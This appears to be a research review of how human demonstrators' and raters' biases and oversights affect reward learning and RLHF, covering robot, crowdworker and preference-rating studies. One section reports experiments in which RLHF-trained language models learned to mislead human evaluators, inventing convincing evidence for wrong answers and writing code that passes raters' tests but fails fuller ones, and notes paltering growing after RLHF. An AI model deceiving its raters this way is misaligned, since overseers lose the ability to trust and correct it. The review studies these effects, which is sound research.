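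Preferring simple explanations isn't enough to rule out such contrived ones. A person who always does what is best for some reward behaves exactly like a person who always does what is worst for the opposite reward. The two explanations are about equally simple, and a system that accepted the second would work towards what the person wants to avoid. The result resembles Xing's limit for comparisons, where any reward can fit the raters' choices, given some combination of attention and defaults.

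Learners therefore need assumptions about how people go wrong. In the mazes, the demonstrator may overlook notches but otherwise plans sensibly. An earlier paper, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), allowed for people having false beliefs and giving in to temptation. The paper points out that a model can predict behaviour well and still misidentify what a person values, for example when someone smokes every day but wishes to quit.

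In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. They may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, or they may have wanted the café and avoided the shorter route because it passes a tempting doughnut shop. The learner calculates the probability of each combination of preferences, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation. The route suggests that the person likes noodles if they probably thought the noodle shop was open, but it is not evidence either way if they knew it was closed.

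In another example, a person chooses doughnuts twice and the café once. A learner that doesn't allow for temptation infers that they prefer doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' learner gives a 59 percent probability that they really prefer the café, because their one visit there involved a detour that makes sense as a way to avoid temptation. Of 50 people shown the same choices, 27 (54 percent) thought the person preferred the café, which is hardly distinguishable from an even split. This comparison also measures agreement with human opinion rather than with a known answer, and Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such methods.

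### Learning the errors from data

Listing possible errors in advance is risky because the list may be wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that assumes the cause was a weakness for short-term pleasures may infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

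Shah and colleagues investigated whether a neural network could learn how a demonstrator plans, so that researchers would not have to supply a theory of it. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also needed the learner either to know the demonstrator's reward in some of the tasks or, if it knew none, to start by assuming that the demonstrator plans almost perfectly.

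The researchers simulated 12 demonstrators in grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and half also made random errors. The researchers then found the best plan for the inferred reward and measured what share of the maximum true reward it earned.

| How the learner treated the demonstrator's planning | Average share of the maximum reward |
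|---|---|
| Assumed it was perfect | 67.0% |
| Assumed it was noisy-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned it with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result. The learner with no starting assumption inferred almost worthless rewards, yet it predicted demonstrators' moves in new grids better than the others did. For a demonstrator who planned perfectly, it predicted 72 percent of moves correctly, compared with 64 percent for the learner that started by assuming near-perfect planning. Accurate predictions of someone's behaviour are therefore weak evidence that a learner has correctly inferred what they want.

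Using a neural network to learn how people plan introduces errors, because the network only approximates planning. When the demonstrator planned perfectly, a learner that calculated plans exactly earned 98.1 percent of the maximum reward, compared with 86 to 87 percent for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. But the exact learner did far worse when its assumptions failed, earning only 8.7 percent with a noisy-rational demonstrator.

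The short-sighted demonstrator is the closest to someone with a simplified view of the task, because it considers only nearby rewards and never considers going to the best one. When this demonstrator made no random errors, learning how it plans brought no improvement over assuming that it plans perfectly. The two learned versions earned 81 and 83 percent of the maximum, and assuming perfect planning earned 83 percent.

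Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks, since people may use different shortcuts for different kinds of task. The assumption may also fail when people simplify a task by overlooking something. Someone who has just discovered that notches are passable will plan differently in the next maze.

### When a bias reveals more than perfect planning

Chan and colleagues found that a biased demonstrator can reveal more about a reward than a perfect one, provided the learner knows exactly what the bias is.

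Their clearest example is a driver approaching two cars. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between them, whether or not they care much about speed. One who plans only three or five steps ahead merges if they care little about speed, but otherwise tries to overtake by leaving the road. Only the short-sighted driver's choice therefore reveals something about how much they care about speed.

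The learner in this simulation had four possible rewards to choose between. It remained almost as uncertain as before after watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead, but watching one who planned only three steps ahead reduced its uncertainty by about as much as ruling out two of the four rewards.

Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. A person who always picks the better option will choose coffee over tea every time, whether coffee is worth 1 point more or 3. A noisy-rational person will choose coffee 73 percent of the time if it is worth 1 point more and 95 percent of the time if it is worth 3, so a learner who sees enough choices can work out the difference in value. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks a learner can infer the reward completely from noisy-rational behaviour but can learn nothing about it from perfect behaviour.

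They also simulated seven other biases, including optimism, an illusion of control and several forms of short-sightedness, in 20 randomly generated decision problems. With enough data, every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses led to better inference than perfect planning at some strength.

All of this assumes that the learner has the right model of the demonstrator. When it treated a biased demonstrator as noisy-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. The learner infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one, the same mistake the standard learner makes in the mazes.

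In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. However, the learner needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased demonstrator than from a perfect one.

Whether an oversight can be informative depends on why it happens. Suppose a learner knows that Alice prefers the bakery and wants to find out by how much. If Alice considers routes through unlocked buildings only when the effort seems worthwhile, she will find the way through when the bakery is worth 4 points more to her and miss it when it is worth half a point more. The learner can then infer something about the size of the difference from her choice, which would not be possible if Alice were fully attentive, because she would go to the bakery in both cases.

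But if Alice has never learned that the buildings are unlocked, she will go to the franchise however much she prefers the bakery. Her choice therefore gives no information about how much she prefers one to the other. A learner with a perfect model of her would recognise this, but to learn her preference it would still need to see her choose in a place where she knows the way to both, or ask her.

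Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to give deliberately short-sighted demonstrations so that robots can infer more from them. They haven't tried this with human participants, who would need a simulator for demonstrations that involve leaving the road to overtake.

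## Studies of people who demonstrate, correct robots or write examples

Researchers usually give human participants a goal, such as landing a spacecraft between two flags, and then check what a learning algorithm infers from their attempts.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied people who know what they want but misunderstand how their controls work. They reversed the usual IRL procedure by taking the reward as known and searching for the physics under which a noisy-rational person would most probably have acted as the player did.

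This search needs more than one task, because if a player always steers towards the same landing site, their actions fit the belief that every button leads there. The researchers therefore used nine landing sites.

Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters. They crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. Their choices made the most sense for a slower version of the game.

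The researchers then used this finding to help players. The computer used the slower physics to work out where a player expected each button press to take the craft, then fired the engines that would take it there in the real game. Players succeeded in landing significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

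The computer had learned the slower physics from earlier players' flights, and each new player's unassisted flights led to the same estimate. The players therefore seem to have shared an error, and averaging over more players would not have removed it.

It's less clear that the error was a false belief. Someone with slow reactions might play as if the game were slower while knowing how fast it is. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simplified version. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30 percent, which may have made landing easier by itself.

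The human study also didn't include reward learning. The reward-learning experiment used simulated users who were wrong about what their buttons did. Standard IRL failed to recover these users' goals, but it succeeded when given an estimate of their false beliefs.

### Corrections that change too much

People can also teach a robot by pushing its arm while it works. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee too high above a table. Someone pushes the arm down and accidentally tilts the cup. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) studies what the robot should learn from such a push. It includes work the team first published in 2018 as *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*.

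The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features. The push turns its planned path ξ_r into a corrected path ξ_h, and the robot updates its weights θ by

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\bigl(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\bigr)$$

Here Φ is the total of each feature along a path, and α determines how strongly the robot reacts to one push. Suppose α is 1 and the push raises closeness to the table by 0.6 but lowers the cup's uprightness by 0.2. The robot adds 0.6 to its weight for closeness, as the person intended, but it also subtracts 0.2 from its weight for uprightness, so it gives less priority to keeping the coffee from spilling.

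The one-feature rule updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In this example, the robot learns about closeness and doesn't change the weight on uprightness. The rule updates the wrong feature if the accidental change is larger than the intended one. A person who wants to change two things has to push separately for each.

Twelve people tried both rules on a real robot arm. The researchers chose the correct weights, showed participants the path they should teach, and told them which rule the robot was using. In one task, only the cup's height was wrong, and in the other, its angle was wrong too.

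When both features were wrong, the one-feature rule led to a final reward significantly closer to the correct one. When only the height was wrong, the rule protected the cup's angle but left the height further from its target, perhaps because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it. In both tasks, the robot's weights moved in the wrong direction less often, and participants reported having to undo fewer mistakes, but they didn't save any time or effort.

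These participants knew how they wanted the cup angled but found it hard to achieve by pushing an arm with seven joints. A robot that treats every part of a push as intended can't distinguish them from people who don't mind spilling coffee.

### Features that demonstrations leave out

The same ambiguity affects complete demonstrations. In an example from *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a person repeatedly guides a robot arm across a table while concentrating on keeping a cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't mind how close it gets to the laptop or was too busy with the cup to control the distance. The paper's method identifies relevant features that vary widely across demonstrations and requests new demonstrations that take those features into account.

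In a test with a real robot arm, the researchers told 12 participants to keep a mug upright, close to the table, and away from both a laptop and people. They repeated these aims before each condition. They then added each person's demonstrations to a fixed set of earlier ones, fitted a reward, and scored the paths that this reward ranked highest, from 0 for the worst available path to 1 for the best.

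The new demonstrations improved the result by 0.021 when the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. The result got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it first showed participants what it had learned so far. Reminding people of all four aims was evidently not enough to improve the result.

The difference is only about 4 percent of the distance between the worst and best paths. Some of it may come from how the reward was fitted, because the learner gave the named feature extra weight in the demonstrations that followed an explanation. The researchers also chose in advance which feature the robot would be unsure about, so we can't learn from the study how often people neglect a feature on their own. Still, it is one of the few experiments that follow real people's demonstrations through to a learned reward.

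*Showing versus Doing* (2026) reports an older experiment with grids of coloured tiles. Some participants did the task, while others showed someone how to do it. This affected how well a standard IRL learner could recover the reward. The paper's model of teaching predicts that people demonstrating a task choose moves that distinguish the true reward from other possible ones. Someone only trying to reach the goal has no reason to make clear which tiles they would have avoided on a different route.

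*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) points out that medical data may lack observations that were available to the person making the decision. For example, a doctor might notice that a patient looks frail and withhold a drug, but nobody writes down the frailty. The decision then looks like a mistake, and standard IRL can infer a misleading reward from it. The paper's method finds the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal.

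### Where demonstrators look

Few recent studies measure what demonstrators pay attention to. The most direct, *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues, 2025), tracked the eyes of 16 people as they moved a fork or spoon to a cup or a knife rest. Participants used their bare hands or one of several devices that imitate a robot's gripper or its view of the scene.

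When people used their bare hands, they looked mainly at the object they were about to pick up or the place where they wanted to put it. When they controlled a distant gripper through a second robot arm, they looked more at the gripper. Their gaze shifted back towards the objects when they were asked to look at them.

Ishida and colleagues then trained robots to imitate one set of recorded movements, using gaze data from different devices to decide which part of the camera image to keep clear. The robot picked up the fork in 12 of 16 attempts with gaze data from bare-handed participants, 7 with no gaze data, and none with gaze data from people who had controlled the distant gripper.

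These failures don't mean that the distracted participants gave worse demonstrations, because the movements were the same in every case. The failures apply only to robots that learn from gaze, and these robots copied behaviour without inferring a reward. Gaze is also an imperfect measure of what people are considering, since someone can steer around a laptop without looking at it.

*CIVIL* (2025) lets demonstrators tell the robot what matters by placing markers or giving instructions such as "look at the light on the coffee machine". This helps when demonstrators have a feature in mind that their movements don't make clear, but it can't supply a feature they have forgotten.

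### Questions written with little effort

Language models also learn from demonstrations, which are example answers that people write. There are even fewer measurements of what these writers attend to than of what people who teach robots attend to. The closest evidence comes from two studies of people who wrote questions for datasets that train and test language models. Both studies measured the effects on models that answer questions. They can show that writers' shortcuts affect a trained model, but not how those shortcuts would affect a reward, because neither study fitted one.

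Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, paid 73 crowdworkers to write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about short passages from Wikipedia. They asked for difficult questions that nobody could answer from the question or the passage alone. They also recorded keystrokes and working time, and looked for six signs that a worker was taking shortcuts:

- spending little time
- writing little
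- listing the correct answer first
- taking the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage
- reusing the same wording from question to question
- copying text from the passage

To check whether these signs were related to how people think, the researchers gave workers the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a carpet and a lamp cost $450 together, and the carpet costs $400 more than the lamp, how much does the lamp cost? Many people say $50, but the correct answer is $25.

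Among the 49 workers who took the test, Malaviya and colleagues report "significant, medium correlations" between the signs of heuristic use and the test scores, with the highest correlation for a combination of all the signs. However, the researchers measured most of the signs in several ways and kept the measure that correlated best with the test, which may make the link look stronger than it is. They also acknowledge that they can't establish whether any particular worker was using a heuristic.

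The workers' shortcuts were associated with three differences in the data and the models.

**Workers who showed more signs of taking shortcuts wrote questions that were easier to answer by shortcut.** The researchers trained models that saw only part of each test item. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, but a model that never saw the passage was right 42 percent of the time, and one that never saw the question 59 percent. These models did best on items from the workers with the strongest signs of shortcuts. How long workers took and how much they wrote were only weakly related to this, so a developer who screened workers by speed alone could miss much of the problem.

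For each sign, the researchers trained models on questions from the third of workers who showed it most strongly. These models did worse on other workers' questions than models trained on equally many questions from randomly chosen workers.

| Sign of shortcuts | Accuracy after training on the workers who showed it most | Accuracy after training on random workers |
|---|---|---|
| Little time | 84.3% | 87.4% |
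| Little writing | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Correct answer listed first | 87.3% | 87.9% |
| Answer from first or last sentence | 84.8% | 88.1% |
| Repeated wording | 86.9% | 86.6% |
| Copied text | 83.8% | 86.9% |
| All signs combined | 83.4% | 86.9% |

Five of the seven comparisons show a drop of more than three points. Part of the drop may come from the test rather than the training, because models trained on the shortcut-takers' questions were tested on more careful workers' questions, which were probably harder.

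**The quarter of workers with the strongest signs also wrote worse questions.** The researchers labelled the questions by hand and found that this group's were less often valid. Readers could more often answer them by matching words in the question to words in the passage, and less often had to combine information from several sentences.

Malaviya and colleagues then tried, but failed, to predict when workers would take shortcuts. They tested the length of the passage, how few names it contained, and how many questions the worker had already written. The average correlations between these factors and the signs of shortcuts ranged from −0.09 to 0.16, and none was significant. Difficulty or tiredness may still cause shortcuts, since few workers can have faced a very hard passage or become very tired. No passage was longer than 250 words, and the researchers asked workers to write no more than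 32 questions each.

### Habits that start with the instructions

Writers can also adopt someone else's narrow view of a task. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets of examples that crowdworkers wrote after reading instructions. They identified the most common wording among the sample questions in each set of instructions. On average, that wording appeared in 73 percent of the sample questions and about 61 percent of the questions workers wrote.

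In one dataset about how long events last, every sample question began with "how long", and so did 88 percent of the test questions. Workers could have asked "for how much time" or "what is the duration". In five of the datasets, the favoured wording was even more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions.

To check whether some wordings are just the natural way to ask about a topic, Parmar and colleagues ran a small experiment with ten graduate students in language processing. When the instructions included sample questions, 68 percent of the students' questions about durations used the "how long" pattern, compared with 38 percent without them. On a second task, the favoured pattern's share was 32 percent with samples and 8 percent without.

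This narrowness can carry over to a model. One of the datasets, DROP, tests numerical reasoning, and many of its questions ask "how many" yards, points or touchdowns. A model trained only on questions of this type scored 75.7 out of 100 on new ones like them, but 31.8 on the rest. When trained on the full dataset, it scored 76.0 and 78.9 on the same two groups, so the other questions weren't inherently harder. The gap was usually much smaller in the other datasets, and larger models tended to be less affected.

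To keep writers from following the samples in their instructions too closely, Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each writer a different random selection from a varied and growing pool. Choosing more careful writers may not solve the problem, since even graduate students in the field followed the samples. Hiring a larger number of writers would not solve it either, because everyone on a project reads the same instructions.

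## Controlled experiments with human raters

In a controlled experiment, researchers can change the tone of an answer, the time allowed or what the rater expects, while keeping the rest of the task the same, and see whether people's judgments change. If the task has a known right answer, they can also count the errors that raters miss.

The two best-known experiments of this kind date from 2023 and 2024. They used language models far weaker than those of 2026, so the error rates don't apply to current systems. The experiments are still useful as evidence of what people notice when they judge a text quickly.

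### What an overall score leaves out

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how well a single quality score reflects the errors in a text. Their first study used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

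The researchers then calculated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information from the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they were too rare in these texts for the study to detect one.

Careless clicking is a poor explanation for this result. In attention checks where one of the two texts answered a different request, raters scored that text lower more than 97 percent of the time. But raters can spot an off-topic text at a glance, so the checks don't show whether they verified any facts. They probably had little time to do so. Raters earned £0.30 per pair of texts, and the median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than 90 seconds on each pair.

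The low weight on factual errors has possible explanations besides oversight. The instructions asked raters how happy they would be with each response as users of the chatbot, and some people may be happy with a product description that gets a detail wrong. The error marks were also unreliable, because the crowdworkers who made them missed many factual errors. If a text contained an error that nobody marked, its low score would count as evidence that something other than factual errors lowers scores.

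In the attention checks, raters also had trouble judging one feature at a time. They marked the misplaced texts as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions, although neither depends on the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early impression of a text and, if it is bad, expect errors of every kind. Raters asked to score accuracy and style separately may therefore still let one affect the other.

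### Confident wording and missed errors

The second study changed the tone of the texts. The researchers gave the language models hidden instructions to sound uncertain, sound authoritative, use simple words or use complex language. They collected 1,500 texts, and separate groups of crowdworkers rated the texts' quality, errors and style. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused to answer.

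| Hidden instruction | Texts in which raters reported a factual error | Texts in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in the authoritative texts, although the researchers found about twice as many there as in the uncertain ones. The gap between raters and researchers was 22 percentage points for authoritative texts and 5 points for uncertain ones. These raters had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so they can't have thought accuracy was irrelevant.

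The researchers' figures come from about 60 texts or fewer per style, so the true error rates are uncertain. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could see the tone of each text. But the raters' figures come from many more texts, and the raters reported clearly fewer errors as the tone became more confident.

Quality scores correlated with how assertive (0.68) and how complex (0.53) the texts were. These correlations don't show how much raters reward tone alone, because better texts may simply sound more assertive, and the instruction to sound uncertain also changed the content of the answers. For example, when asked how to make sloe gin, one model wrote that it didn't know much about it and explained how to make ordinary gin instead, an answer that deserves a low score whatever its tone.

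Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models they compared at the same level of quality. They call this evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

### Answers trained to win approval

The first study measured what raters miss in existing texts, but training can also change how hard errors are to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a language model's answers from before and after RLHF.

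In one task, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

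The researchers trained the story model in two ways, using a reward model that had learned either from people's judgments of similar arguments or from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study usually wrote two or three simple tests and then made up their minds.

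| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. In the Chatbot Arena case, correctness fell from about 52 percent to about 50 percent. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time.

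Raters tried at least as hard after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

After training, the story model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, so people relied more on running tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58 percent of the full set, but it was easier to read, and the rater quickly found the mistake.

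When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, raters' approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the effect.

### A re-run with a newer model

It is less clear that ordinary RLHF would produce the same flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the original study's code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens during training. By their estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the examples then contained too little information to determine the right answer. The reward models were given only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

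Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and asked it to reason step by step. They also gave both the model and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they used the newer model but cut the stories as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, since people judging long texts in practice can't check everything either. This is a fair description of many raters, but the original paper had presented its training as standard practice and hadn't mentioned the missing stories. A reward model that isn't given the story can't check answers against it, regardless of what the human raters noticed. We therefore can't tell from the question-answering results whether raters'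 oversights made the model more persuasive without making it more accurate.

The programming result is closer to this report's question, because the researchers based the reward on how real people checked programs. But the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read.

The re-run didn't repeat the human part of the experiment, so it doesn't challenge the finding that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers. It does cast doubt on how often normal training would produce such models.

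Later work suggests that checking individual facts may not be enough. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, so a rater who looked up each one would find nothing false. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) analysed the decisions that evaluators made after using an AI assistant in a marketplace. Before RLHF, paltering harmed those decisions about as much as unverified claims did. After RLHF, paltering became more harmful.

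### Beliefs about what a system can do

A rater's judgment can also depend on something that isn't in either output. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly. Someone who expects the car to make mistakes may prefer the longer road, even after watching a video of it driving safely along the cliff.

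They describe such a rater with a variant of the noisy-rational model:

$$\log\frac{P(1\text{ over }2)}{P(2\text{ over }1)}=\alpha\left(\sum_{t}\gamma^tA^{b}_{1,t}-\sum_{t}\gamma^tA^{b}_{2,t}\right)$$

Here b is how the rater believes the system will behave. A^b is the advantage of each action in a video, which is how much better the action is than the system's usual choice in that situation if the system then behaves as the rater expects. As before, γ is the discount factor, and α plays the same role as β in the original formula.

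Suppose reaching the destination by the cliff road is worth 10 points, falling is worth -90, and taking the longer road is worth 5. A rater who thinks the car has a 1 percent chance of falling values the cliff road at 9 points and prefers it. A rater who thinks the chance is 10 percent values it at 0 and prefers the longer road. Both raters want the same things, but a learner that assumes both expect perfect driving will infer that the second rater cares less about arriving quickly.

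To test whether beliefs affect real choices, the researchers showed one group of participants a simulated car driving well and another group a car that drifted across lanes and crashed. A third group saw neither video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that left less room for mistakes. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015).

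The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. Each group had 46 people after the researchers excluded many participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. So the experiment is evidence that beliefs can change preferences, but it doesn't show what raters normally believe about a system.

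People who have seen the car crash give more useful feedback if it really does crash often, so a change like this isn't necessarily a mistake. In a simulation with artificial raters, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often a system made random moves near a cliff and how often the rater expected it to. Accurate expectations led to the best result in three of four cases. In the fourth, the system made random moves 10 percent of the time, and it did best when the rater assumed it made none.

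### When reporting an error takes extra work

Some annotators review suggestions from an AI system instead of comparing two answers. If accepting a suggestion takes one click but rejecting it requires finding the right value, the task gives them a reason to accept.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 participants in the United States. Each person looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. For each table, they saw a number that an AI system had supposedly extracted and judged whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves and included errors on purpose. Half the participants could just reject a suggestion, while the others also had to enter the correct value.

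People who had to enter the value let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent. This suggests that the extra work made them less willing to report an error rather than less attentive, because less attentive raters should also have made more mistakes with the correct suggestions. In terms of Xing's model of limited attention, the raters' default moved towards accepting while their attention stayed about the same.

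This can still harm training despite the slightly higher accuracy. The errors that people let through are the machine's own, so a system trained on the reviewed data can learn to repeat them.

People caught some kinds of errors far more often than others. They caught 82 percent of wrongly copied numbers and about 77 percent of numbers taken from the wrong row or column. But they caught only 31 percent of numbers that came from the right place but broke a rule for what counts as a valid figure, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Each kind of error appeared in only a few tables, so the exact percentages may depend on those tables. The difference still fits the idea that people check what they can see at a glance and miss errors they would have to apply a rule to find.

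The researchers also offered some participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate tenth, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may have already been trying but not understood the rules well enough. Showing participants three correct or three incorrect suggestions at the start also had no clear effect on their later judgments. People who had expressed more favourable attitudes to AI in an earlier survey missed more errors.

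### Raters without a settled preference

All these explanations assume that people have a standard in mind but fail to apply it fully. A rival explanation is that raters often have no settled preference for the label to record.

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) bases this argument on 60 years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same policy question at different times. He called these answers "non-attitudes", meaning that people had no opinion but answered anyway. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so different wording or order can change their choice.

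Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same signs in PRISM, an existing dataset in which people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases where the same person gave identical replies to an identical prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 57 percent of the cases as non-attitudes and 32 percent as preferences constructed on the spot.

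These percentages don't describe raters in general, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also classified the cases partly by content. They assumed nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, so an inconsistent score for one counted as a non-attitude almost by definition.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how common the problem is. People rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100, including three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases and by less than 15 points in 71 percent. In the most extreme case, someone gave 100 to one request for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety limits and 0 to the other version. The inconsistent ratings didn't simply cancel out, since the less consistent half of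 the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain these results well, since the PluriHarms raters had passed attention checks and rated clear-cut requests sensibly. But as in the study by Hosking and colleagues, passing such checks mainly rules out people who weren't reading. A rater who didn't know the technical terms in one of the reactor requests might miss the danger and still pass every check.

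### Defending a choice they did not make

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly raters hold the preferences they have just expressed. The experiment adapts earlier research on "choice blindness", in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then received the other photograph. They noticed the swap only 13 percent of the time and often explained why they preferred the face they had rejected.

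Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, the researchers showed them a new page with an answer labeled as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why it was better. Four times per person, this was the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to report 91 percent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never reported one.

In one example, a participant chose an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

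The explanations are more mixed than the 91 percent figure suggests. People clearly defended the answer they hadn't chosen in only 21 percent of the swaps. In 34.5 percent, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that they remembered it and didn't notice or mention the swap. In another 35.5 percent, their reasons were too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models did most of this sorting, although a person checked their first round of classifications.

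The swaps also happened after people chose, so they didn't make the original choices wrong. Someone can have good reasons for choosing an answer and forget its exact wording a moment later, especially when the page shows only one answer and says they picked it. The experiment is better evidence that people's explanations are unreliable than that their choices are arbitrary.

Wu then reversed some of the labels in a large public dataset to see how unreliable choices would affect reward models. Reversing 10 percent of the labels at random lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two reward models by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved at 16 percent for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one.

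Reversing the 30 percent of pairs with the closest scores did far more damage than reversing the 30 percent with the clearest difference. Wu considers reversing close pairs realistic because people are probably least sure about them. But the test reversed every one of these pairs, and people with no preference would choose the opposite answer only about half the time. The test better represents cases where raters overlook the same thing, which can lead most of them to the same wrong answer.

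### Distinguishing oversight from indecision

The two explanations call for different responses. If raters overlook a feature, developers can help them notice it. If raters have no settled preference, showing them the answers more clearly may not help, and it might be better to let them say that they don't mind. The following observations would help distinguish the two explanations.

| What the researcher does | If raters overlook a feature | If raters have no settled preference |
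|---|---|---|
| Ask the same person about the same pair weeks later | They usually make the same choice | They often make a different choice |
| Reword the question without changing its meaning | Choices change little | Choices often change |
| Point out a proven error in one answer | Choices move away from that answer and stay there | Choices may move, but they drift back later |
| Point out a trivial detail instead | Choices change little | Choices move about as much as they do for a real error |
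| Give everyone more time and reliable sources | Raters agree more with each other and with the facts | Much of the disagreement remains |

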